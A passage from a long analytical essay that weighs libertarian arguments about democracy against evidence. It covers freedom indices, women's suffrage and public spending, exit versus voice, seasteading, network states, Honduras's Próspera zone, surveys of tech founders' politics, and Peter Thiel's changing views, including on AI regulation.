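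He also treats interest rates as a measure of how far ahead a society looks, and argues that the higher rates of the twentieth century show that democracy made people short-sighted. But in the 2010s, democracies such as Switzerland and Germany could borrow for ten years at rates below zero. Few people would conclude that the Swiss and the Germans had become more far-sighted than anyone before them, so interest rates are a poor measure of foresight.

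Slenzok (2024), in *Monarchy as private property government*, shares Hoppe's low opinion of democracy but rejects his preference for monarchy. A landowner in a free market prospers by serving customers, whereas a king collects taxes whether or not his subjects value what he does. That is how Mobutu Sese Seko could live in luxury while Zaire collapsed. Kings also want power, and may value a province more for its fortresses and recruits than for its trade.

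Slenzok's best objection concerns free speech. A newspaper that calls for a republic threatens the royal family's property, and the further ahead the king plans, the more reason he has to close it. The long horizon that is supposed to discourage him from taking his subjects' wealth therefore gives him a reason to restrict their other freedoms. Another critic, in *A Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe’s Thesis on Lesser Harmfulness of Monarchy*, argues that a longer horizon does not even show that a king will violate property rights less.

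European history gives some idea of how owners behaved. De Long and Shleifer (1993), in *Princes and Merchants*, studied western Europe between 1050 and 1800, using the population of large cities as a rough measure of prosperity. A region's city population grew by about 120,000 more in a century free of absolutist rule than in a century under an absolute prince. They suggest that princes set taxes to maximize revenue, while merchants and landowners with a say in government had to pay the taxes themselves.

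That explanation may be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *European City-States and Economic Growth* (2012) notes that historians have found that cities like Florence taxed much more heavily than feudal states. Regions that were already prosperous may also have been better at resisting princes. The regions that did well had merchant oligarchies or assemblies of landowners, which almost nobody could vote for, so the study is evidence for checks on rulers and only indirectly for democracy.

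### Mises's case for elections

Like Hoppe, Ludwig von Mises belonged to the Austrian school of economics, but he drew the opposite conclusion about democracy. *Two Cheers for Democracy*, an article on a libertarian website, quotes Mises's *Socialism* (1922), where he wrote that liberalism "demands democracy at once", even where liberals can expect only disadvantages from it.

He argues on practical grounds that no government can survive forever against the wishes of most of the people it rules. If a liberal government loses their support, an election replaces it peacefully. Without elections, its opponents have to revolt, and civil war does more damage to trade and liberty than a bad parliament does. Liberals therefore have to persuade people, which Thiel had given up on by 2009.

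The first step in this argument is too strong. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s, and nobody knows whether most North Koreans want it to, but it has kept power with censorship, informers and prison camps. A ruler who wants to keep free markets against the settled wishes of the majority will have to stop that majority from organising, publishing and striking, so the society will not be free. Mises's conclusion therefore holds for anyone who wants an unpopular government to stay both liberal and in power.

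Mises didn't always keep to it. In 1927 he called fascism an "emergency makeshift" that had saved European civilisation for the moment. Caldwell and Montes point out that most of the book containing that remark defends classical liberalism, and that Mises, who was Jewish, later had to flee the Nazis. His remark has the same weakness as Hayek's on Chile, since people who welcome a dictator for an emergency don't get to decide when the emergency ends.

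### Freedom in democracies and autocracies

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Human Freedom Index 2025* (2025) can be used to test some of this. It scores 165 countries and territories on 87 indicators of personal, civil and economic liberty, with data up to 2023. It defines freedom as negative liberty, so a country does not score well merely for holding elections.

In *HFI25*, Mitchell (2025) reports that Switzerland, Denmark and New Zealand rank highest on the Human Freedom Index and that the United States ranks fifteenth. Social Justice Ireland's *The Human Freedom Index 2025* lists Iran, Syria, Sudan, Yemen and Myanmar at the bottom. The top three are all democracies, and none of the bottom five is. Denmark's rank is especially hard to reconcile with Thiel's view, because Denmark is one of the most heavily taxed countries in the world. Morocco, whose king still holds real power, ranks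 129th and scores higher on economic freedom than on freedom of expression and assembly, as Slenzok's argument would predict.

A ranking does not show what causes what. Rich countries tend to be both free and democratic, and a free press and honest elections may sustain each other. A libertarian who considers taxation the main threat to liberty could also object to the index's weights, under which Denmark's record on speech and courts offsets its high taxes.

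V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on several kinds of democracy. Its index of electoral democracy is of limited use here because it includes freedom of expression and association, so it rises and falls with civil liberty by construction. The index does not include economic freedom, and a country can have a high level of one and a low level of the other.

Studies that follow countries over time come closer to testing cause and effect. The economists Jakob de Haan and Jan-Egbert Sturm found in 2003 that developing countries with more political freedom made larger gains in economic freedom between 1975 and 1990. In 2012 Martin Rode and James Gwartney found that economic freedom generally increased after transitions to democracy. Gwartney helped create the Fraser Institute's index of economic freedom, so he had no reason to measure it in a way that favoured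 the welfare state. Some of these countries were leaving communism, and their economies could hardly have become less free. Even so, if voters reliably used their new power to abolish markets, these studies should have found the opposite.

Evidence on growth also matters, because people often justify a strongman by the prosperity he will bring. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) compared 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent over 25 years. Countries often democratise during a slump and might have recovered anyway, so the study adjusts for each country's recent growth. It also checks the result using regional waves of democratisation. The Atlantic Council's *2025 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2025) gives a smaller gain of 8.8 per cent over 20 years, compared with similar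 autocracies. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither estimate supports giving up elections for the sake of growth.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

Hong Kong and Singapore are the best evidence against the view that markets need full democracy. They have held the top two places in the Fraser Institute's index for most of its history, and Hong Kong once led the Human Freedom Index as well. Yet British Hong Kong long had no elected legislators, and one party has governed Singapore since 1959.

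Hong Kong's residents depended for their freedom on the restraint of people they could not remove, as in Pettit's example of the doorkeeper. They had no vote on the transfer to China in 1997, or on the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 after a year of mass protests. The authorities then arrested the editors of *Apple Daily*, the best-known pro-democracy newspaper, and froze its assets and its founder's shares. The paper closed in June 2021. Its founder lost control of his property because of his politics, so even his economic freedom was only as secure as his political freedom.

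Singapore has been more stable, but it is an odd model for libertarians. The state owns most of the land, houses about four-fifths of residents in flats it built, makes workers save for their pensions and conscripts young men for two years. It also holds regular elections, and although the ruling party has large advantages, including tight laws on protest and the press, it still has to win votes.

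The harder problem is predicting which kind of autocracy a country will get. Burma, like Singapore, gained independence from Britain after the Second World War. The army took over in 1962, and the country, now called Myanmar, is one of the five least free in the world. Supporters of strong government in 1960 could not have known whether they would get Singapore's outcome or Burma's. Elections can also produce bad rulers, but they give people a way to remove them before the damage becomes permanent.

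### Women's votes and the growth of government

Thiel's claim that women's votes and welfare had doomed capitalist democracy in America is narrower than any of this and easier to test. *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* (Lott and Kenny, 1999) offers the best evidence for part of it.

Lott and Kenny used the fact that American states gave women the vote at different times. Twenty-nine states, including Wyoming in 1869, did so before the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920, and the other 19 did so because of it. Lott and Kenny aligned the states by the year women first voted and compared spending before and after that year, using data from 1870 to 1940. On average, state spending per head had been falling before women voted. Within 11 years of their first votes, it rose from $101 to $208, adjusted for inflation.

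Lott and Kenny found very similar effects in the 12 of the last 19 states that had not approved the amendment and had to accept it anyway. This helps answer the objection that states which wanted more government might also have been keener on women's suffrage. They also argue that the First World War was not the cause, because spending in the late-adopting states kept falling for at least a year after the war ended. Their study is much better evidence than anything in Thiel's essay.

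But it does not support a claim as large as his. The doubling is a raw average that does not adjust for anything else that changed, such as the spread of cars and the roads they needed. Once Lott and Kenny adjusted for other factors, the effect was much smaller. *What do women want?*, a later study by other economists, reports their estimate as an immediate rise of 14 per cent, followed by one of 28 per cent over a longer period. Even compounded, these rises come to 46 per cent, less than half the raw increase. State governments accounted for only about a tenth of public spending at the time, so a 14 per cent rise in their budgets would have added about 1.4 per cent to the total. Lott and Kenny did find that members of Congress voted in a more liberal direction after women in their states got the vote, so federal spending may have been affected too.

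Evidence from other countries is mixed. *What do women want?* covers 46 countries and uses the spread of women's suffrage around the world to try to separate its effect from that of local politics. A country that gave women the vote because others were doing so is a cleaner test than one where a party that favoured high spending pushed it through. The study found that, on average, women's suffrage raised neither social spending nor total government spending, and it notes that women tended to be more conservative than men in the first half of the twentieth century. But a 2008 study by Toke Aidt and Bianca Dallal of six western European countries between 1869 and 1960 found that suffrage raised social spending by 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of national output in the short run, and by several times as much later. Women's votes probably did increase spending in some places, including the United States,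 but this is not a general rule.

### Higher spending and lost freedom

Even if Lott and Kenny are right that women's suffrage increased government spending, Thiel still needs to show that it made people less free. For a strict libertarian, the two are nearly the same, because taxes pay for the spending. A classical liberal would first ask what the money was spent on. The economist Grant Miller found in 2008 that American cities sharply increased spending on public health after women got the vote, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Much of the money went on door-to-door hygiene campaigns against infectious disease. Many classical liberals would accept a tax for that purpose, because one family's infection endangers the neighbours.

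Any count of freedom must also include what women gained from the vote. If freedom means sharing in making the laws, about half of all adults gained a large part of it at once, although southern states still kept most black women from voting. If it means non-domination, women gained some protection against legislators who had never had to answer to them.

Some women became freer even on the negative conception of liberty, because the law interfered less with them after they could vote. An act of 1907 stripped American women of their citizenship if they married foreigners. Congress repealed most of that rule in 1922, two years after the Nineteenth Amendment. Such reforms were also possible without women's votes, since all-male legislatures in most states had given married women control of their own property during the nineteenth century.

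Switzerland is a clearer case. Swiss women got the vote in national elections only in 1971, and for years afterwards a wife still needed her husband's consent, at least tacitly, to take a job. A new marriage law that abolished this rule passed a referendum in 1985 with about 55 per cent of the vote, although surveys suggested that most men had voted against it. The freedom to sell one's own labour is as basic as any that libertarians defend, and Swiss wives owed it to a majority vote that would probably have failed if only men had voted.

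## Leaving a state instead of voting in it

In 1980, a Swiss wife whose husband didn't want her to take a job could have moved to Denmark, where wives didn't need their husbands' consent to work. Moving would have changed the law she lived under without her having to wait for a referendum or persuade any voters. But she would have needed money, a residence permit and a new language, and her friends in Switzerland would still have needed their husbands' permission to work.

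Some libertarians hope to make leaving a state easy enough that people can get their freedom by choosing among governments. Thiel's call to escape politics is one version of this hope. Economists and philosophers had worked on the idea for decades before technology investors took it up.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named the two options "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a badly run firm, organisation or country, while voice means trying to change it from within by complaining, organising or voting.

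Hirschman's book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway, which was losing even long-distance peanut freight to lorries. Competition should have forced the railway to improve, but it didn't. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, and that they would also have made the most trouble if they had been stuck with the trains. Because the government covered the railway's losses, its managers got rid of their harshest critics without suffering for it.

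The same thing can happen to a state school when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, and it can happen to a country. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

Exit can also strengthen voice. A complaint is harder to ignore when it comes with a believable threat to leave, and departures can set off protests, as Hirschman later described in East Germany. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and their flight helped bring others onto the streets, some chanting "we're staying here". The effect seems to depend on who leaves and how much the rulers need them.

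### Towns that compete for residents

In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout published the best-known model of exit. Other economists had argued that no market could supply the right amount of public goods, because people would hide how much they valued something they could enjoy at others' expense. Tiebout replied that at the local level people reveal what they want by moving house.

Suppose two towns have 100 residents each. A swimming pool would cost either town 1,500 a year, or 15 per resident. Swimmers value a pool at 30 a year and everyone else values it at nothing. Town A has 60 swimmers, who outvote the other 40 residents and build a pool. Town B has 40 swimmers, who lose the vote. If the 40 non-swimmers in A swap houses with the 40 swimmers in B, all 100 swimmers have a pool and no non-swimmer pays for it. The towns' combined yearly benefit, after costs, rises from 300 to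 1,500, and neither town has an outvoted minority.

Tiebout's assumptions are strong. He assumes that people move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They all live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. Nothing one town does affects its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, and towns below it try to attract newcomers.

The assumption of free movement matters most for liberty. A non-swimmer in Town A would save 15 a year by leaving, but if moving would cost them the equivalent of 20 a year, they stay and pay for the pool. A government can overcharge residents by as much as it would cost them to leave. The option of leaving therefore gives very little protection to a farmer with an elderly parent, though it gives a good deal to a young programmer with savings.

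Some evidence fits the model. In 1969 the economist Wallace Oates found that higher school spending raised house prices in 53 New Jersey towns and higher taxes lowered them, so buyers were evidently comparing what towns offered. But towns also choose their residents, as when a rich suburb allows houses only on large plots and so keeps out people who would pay less in tax than the town would spend on them.

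### Nozick's framework

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by proposing a framework in which anyone may found a community, join one that will have them, or leave. He thought people differ too much for any one society to suit them all. The communities can be much stricter than a libertarian state. One might abolish private property and another might ban alcohol, because their members chose to live that way. A minimal state stops communities from attacking each other or holding their members captive.

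This is probably the most attractive part of Nozick's book for people who reject his view of tax. But nobody can opt out of the framework, so it still needs a government that everyone has to obey. That government has to decide when a person is really free to leave. Children did not choose their parents' commune and, as Nozick recognised, they need to learn that other places exist. Adults may have given the commune everything they own. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba had no right to a share of its assets, despite their years of work there.

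### Cities on the ocean

Nozick did not say where the new communities would find land. Patri Friedman proposed the ocean in *Beyond Folk Activism* (Cato Unbound, 2009), the essay Thiel was replying to. Friedman treats government as an industry in which countries sell services to citizens. He argues that it serves them badly because all the land is taken, so anyone who wants to start a new government has to win "a war, an election, or a revolution". Switching countries is also expensive and emotionally difficult.

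He does not expect voters to fix this. He cites surveys in which at most 16 per cent of people held libertarian beliefs and argues that honest candidates raise less money because they won't sell favours. Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, describe a catch-22 for reformers, who need competition between governments to get better rules but would have to change the rules to get the competition.

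Friedman's solution is technology, because it changes people's incentives without requiring them to agree first. He points out that birth control slowed population growth far more than campaigns about overpopulation did. An ocean platform costs a lot, but much less than a war. If its buildings are modules that can detach and float away, residents can leave a country and take their homes with them.

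This is an attempt to make Tiebout's assumption of free movement true. It also answers David Hume, who said that people who stay in a country consent to its government about as much as a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Friedman's passenger could leave and take his cabin with him, but he would lose his job, his friends and his children's school unless they moved too.

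Friedman also argues that nobody knows in advance which form of government works best, so people should try many. That is a good reason to allow experiments, but their results would be hard to interpret. If a platform full of healthy, well-paid volunteers prospers with low taxes and no pensions, the same rules might still not suit Ohio, where many residents are old, sick or poor.

Getting people to move has been difficult even on land. The Free State Project asked 20,000 libertarians to settle in New Hampshire, and by 2009, Friedman reports, 9,000 had signed up and 700 had moved. Brian Doherty, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thought it would be harder to persuade people to move to an artificial island. In the Cato Institute's summary of his argument, seasteading depends on the persuasion that Friedman dismisses, because somebody has to convince the settlers first. Those who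 moved to New Hampshire also remained subject to politics. In 2022 a libertarian in the town of Croydon persuaded a thinly attended meeting to cut the school budget by about half, 20 votes to 14. Two months later, another town meeting reversed the cut by 377 votes to 2.

Existing states may also interfere with an ocean settlement. Somin warned in reply to Friedman that governments could cite a treaty to justify suppressing one. Friedman accepted that they might interfere, but said that if they would do so on the ocean, no place is safe. In 2019 an American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, were living in a small floating cabin about 14 nautical miles off Phuket, which they believed was outside Thai waters. Thailand accused them of threatening its sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled, and the navy towed the cabin away.

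Friedman has since turned to projects on land. According to Arena's *Building Atlantis*, he now runs Pronomos Capital, a venture fund for charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws inside an existing country.

### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, would rather start a country online. His 2022 book The Network State gives the order as "cloud first, land last" and presents the plan as a way to do this with existing technology and without an election, a revolution or a war.

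1. A founder gathers an online community around a moral belief that the outside world rejects. It can be as modest as the belief that sugar is bad.
2. The members learn to act together, which makes them a "network union".
3. They raise money to buy flats, houses and shops around the world and link these over the internet. Srinivasan calls this a "network archipelago".
4. They publish a verifiable count of their members, income and land, and use it to seek diplomatic recognition from an existing government. With recognition, the community becomes a network state.

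Srinivasan argues for the last step on the grounds that most countries are small. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 55 per cent have fewer than 10 million people, and some online influencers have a million followers. He also compares a network state to Bitcoin, which people mocked until it grew valuable. El Salvador and the Central African Republic then made it legal tender.

Neither argument is very strong. Recognition depends mostly on what other governments want. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan, which has about 23 million people, while almost every state deals with Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand. The Bitcoin precedent has also weakened. The Central African Republic repealed its Bitcoin law in 2023, and in 2025 El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept the currency, as a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

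The Network State's *On Network States* explains how such a place would govern. New members sign a "social smart contract", a digital agreement that gives an administrator limited power over their accounts and deposits. If a member misbehaves, an online court could freeze the deposit and lock the member out of every building the community owns. Srinivasan says that for a long time a new society would leave violent criminals to the police of the surrounding country. The network state would therefore start out relying on police funded by other people's taxes, though a defender could fairly reply that members living in France or Texas pay those taxes too.

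### Próspera

Honduras has gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a strongly critical account, describes how the project began. In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow special regions with their own laws, following a proposal by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. That December Congress dismissed four of the judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it passed a similar amendment creating "employment and economic development zones", known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The project was meant to protect enterprise from politics, but it began with Congress removing a constitutional check of the kind that Hayek and Somin recommend.

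Próspera, on the island of Roatán, became the first working zone in 2020. It belongs to a company led by the Venezuelan-American financier Erick Brimen. According to Tercera Información, its backers include venture funds led by Thiel and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

The law let such zones have their own taxes, customs, courts, labour rules and police. A national committee appointed by the Honduran government oversaw them. Inside Próspera, a technical secretary runs the administration and a council of nine makes the rules. Under its charter, residents and landowners elect five members and the company appoints four. Decisions need six votes, so the company's appointees can block any decision. Residents sign a contract with the zone before they move in. Firms in regulated industries that carry liability insurance may choose which of several dozen countries' rules to follow, or propose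 their own.

Many Hondurans saw the zones as a sale of national territory. Xiomara Castro campaigned against them and won the presidency in 2021, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. The company argued that the law and Honduras's investment treaties had guaranteed its rules for 50 years. It took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. According to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), it is claiming US$10.7 billion. That is more than a quarter of Honduras's annual output.

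Honduras left ICSID in August 2024. A month later, a majority of the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. According to *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026), the judges held that the zones violated constitutional articles on territory, justice and economic planning that Congress has no power to amend. The ruling applies retroactively from the day the law was passed, as if the zones had never been legal.

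Próspera has kept operating anyway. In September 2026 it swore in a "civil prosecutor", and the state's lawyers responded with a criminal complaint accusing that official and the technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, of treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). The next day, Próspera proposed talks with the state (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

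Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August to reassure foreign investors, as El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports. But the zones were still legally void in late September, according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026). The arbitration was still at the evidence stage, and the state's chief lawyer expected the arbitrators to inspect the site in October.

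The investors have a real grievance, because they spent money under a law that was in force, and a country that cancels its promises after each election will struggle to attract investors. But the people of Crawfish Rock, the neighboring village, had an earlier grievance. They had no vote on the zone because the law required no local referendum in thinly populated areas. The law also allowed the state to expropriate land for zones, which frightened them even though Próspera promised never to ask for this. Hondurans with no connection to Próspera would have to pay any award to the investors.

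Próspera also shows how much a private city depends on states. The Honduran Congress gave the city its powers and later took them away. The city's best remaining protection is a tribunal whose authority comes from treaties between governments.

### The people who stay

The United Nations estimates that 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, fewer than 4% of the world's population. Many more would like to move, but the right to leave a country does not include a right to enter another, so a Honduran nurse who is free to leave may find no country that will admit her. People with money and a good passport have the widest choice of governments, but even they cannot always escape their own. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American on an ocean platform would still have to file a US tax return.

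Defenders reply that costs fall over time, and that air travel and mobile phones also began as luxuries. They add that competition helps even people who never move, much as shoppers who compare prices keep prices down for everyone else. Cato Unbound's *Seasteading and Its Critics* (2009) covers a debate in which Friedman's side made this second argument, that free new societies would press existing governments to reform.

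Choosing a state is like shopping only if everyone pays the same price, but governments can tax mobile people less. Italy, for example, lets wealthy newcomers pay a fixed yearly tax on their foreign income, however large it is, but doesn't offer this to Italians who never left. This kind of competition shifts part of the tax burden from people who can leave to people who can't.

What people who leave owe to those who stay is a harder question. A state may have paid for an engineer's schooling just before she leaves to work elsewhere. Few people would want the state to keep her by force, and a libertarian would say she never agreed to repay it. A loan she accepts as an adult and repays from abroad would meet that objection. It would not help with Hirschman's problem, because the state would recover its money but still lose a citizen who might have complained about the schools.

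### Harms that cross the border

Tiebout assumed that what one town does has no effect on the next, but Friedman's platforms would share an ocean, so what one did could affect the others. Próspera is a smaller example of how effects can spread. The company Minicircle has used the zone's flexible rules to sell an experimental gene therapy to visitors. The patients are adults who chose to go, and someone with a fatal disease might be glad of the chance. But they fly home afterwards, and if something goes wrong years later, a hospital in another country will treat them, often at public expense.

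Próspera requires insurance, and its defenders say an insurer with money at stake may watch a clinic more closely than an official would. That is plausible when a harm has a clear cause and an identifiable victim. Insurance does much less to limit overfishing or carbon emissions, where each settlement adds a little to damage that falls on everyone. Existing states handle these problems badly too, but with thousands of small governments, every treaty would need thousands of signatures, and any government could profit by refusing to sign.

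### Whether residents need a vote

Some critics think the purpose of all this is to end democracy. Gil Durán, a journalist interviewed in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026), describes a group of billionaires who believe it is their destiny to do so. In his own text, Srinivasan is closer to indifferent. He contrasts a "51% democracy", in which a majority outvotes everyone else, with a "100% democracy", in which every resident has chosen to come and can leave at any time, and says either can be legitimate.

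A "100% democracy" need not be a democracy, since its founder could make every decision alone. It resembles Wolff's rule of unanimity, except that residents consent once, when they join, rather than to each law. Srinivasan wants founders to keep enough power to make unpopular decisions, with residents' freedom to leave as the check. He compares this to Ford, whose customers don't care how the company is run.

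But he makes an exception for Google, which he writes is so hard to avoid that "you might want some kind of say" in what happens inside it. He treats this as a rare case, but the same reasoning applies to any place where people settle down. A newcomer can leave easily, but after ten years she may own a flat there, have a child in the local school and run a business whose customers live nearby. The founder can then treat her much worse before she would choose to leave, even though she signed the same contract as a newcomer. So the better a community is at getting people to settle, the more reason they have to want a say in how it is run.

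Housing markets suggest that people understand this. Hotel guests don't ask for a vote on the rules, but people who buy flats in an American condominium normally get one, and the developer usually has to hand control to the owners once most of the flats have sold. Próspera's residents have only part of what condominium owners have, because they can vote for council members but can't outvote the company.

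## What technology founders say about democracy

Srinivasan and Friedman both expect that the freedom to leave will take over much of the role voting has now. They are well known in Silicon Valley but may not be typical of it. Surveys are a better guide to founders' views as a group, and the largest one found fewer libertarians than the industry's reputation suggests.

### What founders told a survey in 2017

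Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs in the last week of February 2017 for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 replied. Most were millionaires, and a typical respondent ran a company with about a hundred employees. For comparison, they questioned 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

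Most of the founders were Democrats, and only 8.8 per cent had supported Trump in 2016. Their views on tax fitted their party. About 83 per cent supported higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, and 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 per cent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, 74 per cent wanted unions to have less influence, and 70 per cent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. On regulation in general, they were closest to Republican donors.

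| Percentage choosing each answer | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want a state limited to defence and police | 23.5 | 5.1 | 68.4 | 43.8 | 62.5 |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, don't regulate business tightly | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| Tax the wealthy and regulate tightly | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 | 53.8 | 28.8 |
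| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Neither | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 | 3.9 | 27.4 |

Oddly, 43.8 per cent of ordinary Democrats endorsed a government that does nothing except defence and policing, although about 90 per cent of them also wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes. At least a third must have endorsed both. Perhaps they liked the end of the minimal-state statement, which said that people would be "left alone to earn whatever they could". The founders' answers were much more consistent, with about 22 per cent opposing redistribution and 23.5 per cent wanting the minimal state.

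So roughly a quarter of the founders were libertarians in Nozick's sense, which is far fewer than among Republican donors but nearly five times the share among Democratic ones. The majority wanted something closer to Denmark, where taxes are high and employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. (Danish unions are strong, though, and most of the founders wanted weaker ones.)

The survey is old. It dates from a month into Trump's first term, before Musk owned Twitter, when the arguments about technology law concerned taxis and drones. It also has gaps unrelated to its age. It under-represents founders whose companies had failed, and it covers people who run companies of a hundred employees, who may not think like the handful who own the largest platforms. Its questions were about policy, so a founder who wanted universal healthcare could still have thought that elections were a bad way to get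 it.

### Values and interests

Broockman and colleagues argue that founders' dislike of regulation reflects their values as well as their financial interests. To test this, they asked founders and members of the public about other people's businesses. Half of each group were asked whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more on holidays. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most of the public, in both parties, thought the florists were being unfair.

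Another experiment varied the industry named in the statement that government regulation "does more harm than good". Founders agreed more strongly when the statement was about technology, by 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The increase was larger among Democratic donors, at 0.46 points, so the founders were not unusually protective of their own industry. They also supported weakening public sector unions, which they never bargain with, almost as much as weakening private sector ones.

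The third test used students at Stanford, the university that produces the most technology founders. Among computer science students, 57 per cent wanted to tax the wealthy without regulating business tightly, compared with 39 per cent of biology students. Many future founders seem to hold these views before they have a company to protect.

None of this rules out self-interest. People who set prices for a living have a reason to want the practice to seem fair in any trade, and computer science students may already be thinking about the companies they will start. In an interview with Gelfand (2020) for *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, Broockman accepted that self-interest explains at least some of the founders' opinions. But it can't explain why people who are rich, or expect to be, want higher taxes on the rich. The sensible conclusion is that many founders sincerely believe regulation does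 harm. They may still be wrong, but their opponents have to answer their arguments as well as point out their self-interest.

*A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) compared 49,790 tweets by 30 of the 100 richest people in technology, those with verified English-language Twitter accounts, with the same number from ordinary American users. The tech elite took a more meritocratic view of the world than the ordinary users did. They often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other very rich people did.

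Brockmann and colleagues call the group's relationship to democracy contradictory because its members support democratic practices in general, but their wealth gives them an influence that undermines democratic equality, often without their noticing. That is plausible, but counting words can't establish it. The method ignores grammar and context, so a tweet that praises democracy can look much like one that mocks it. Tweets also don't show the influence of wealth.

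*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) takes a closer look, analysing two longer texts by each of its chosen AI executives and venture capitalists and leaving out tweets. But it chose the people who had written most substantially on the subject, so it covers only the most vocal. Finding out what any one founder believes about democracy still requires reading what he has said.

### Thiel after 2009

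Peter Thiel still calls himself a libertarian, with some embarrassment. He told the Hoover Institution in December 2021 that he does so partly because he wants less government and more individual rights, which he considered a good reason. The bad reason, he said, was that the label is a "somewhat cowardly" way of admitting that you will never win and hoping to be left alone.

For a while Thiel had a more hopeful explanation of why voters dislike capitalism. In January 2020 he spoke to Hayek's Mont Pèlerin Society, in a conversation published as Thiel and Robinson (2020), *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism*. He said that young Americans were turning to socialism because they could not acquire capital. Student debt had grown from $300 billion in 2000 to $1.7 trillion, and zoning laws had made houses too expensive. He wanted graduates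 to be able to clear their debts through bankruptcy, with their colleges paying what was owed.

A legislature could do both. If Thiel was right, voters' hostility to markets is partly a reaction to bad laws, and better laws would reduce it. That contradicts the 2009 essay, which treated trying to win people over as futile.

His doubts about crowds are also more democratic than his critics allow. He told the Hoover Institution that a 70 per cent majority may be a very good result, but that a 99.9 per cent majority means you are in North Korea. Condorcet's theorem supports the same suspicion, because people who judge independently hardly ever agree so completely. Mill would have welcomed this as an argument for protecting dissent, but it is no reason to take decisions away from voters.

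By February 2024 Peter Thiel was gloomier. In Conversations with Tyler (2024), an interview series hosted by the economist Tyler Cowen, he compared the United States with Germany in the 1920s. He said that liberalism was "exhausted" and that he suspected democracy, "whatever that means", was too. He did not say what should replace it. He also listed a totalitarian world government among the threats to humanity, and said he found it at least as frightening as nuclear weapons or dangerous AI.

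This fear now shapes what he says about regulation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June 2026, Thiel shared a stage with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and attacked Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* had called for the world to "disarm" artificial intelligence. According to CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV* (2026), Thiel argued that the pope has influence in the West but none in China, so his message slows only one side in the race to build AI, and that the pope is unwittingly working for the Chinese communists. Thiel made the same point in September (Constantin, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*, 2026).

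Thiel gave two closed lectures in Nashville about the Antichrist, a figure he associates with a "one world government" that stops technological progress. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that he presented AI regulation as a path towards such a government. Thiel also complained that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, whereas in 2009 he had complained that voters disliked capitalism.

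Thiel's arguments about China and about world government are hard to combine. If one country's rules fail because its rivals ignore them, the obvious remedy is a treaty that binds the rivals too, but Thiel fears that international control would end in tyranny. Together, his arguments rule out regulating AI at any level, however dangerous it turned out to be. He could correctly answer that a narrow treaty between a few governments is far from a world state, but that would greatly weaken his objection about China. In 2024 he was more balanced, describing a path between two dangers and saying that fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously".

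### Where Thiel leaves libertarianism

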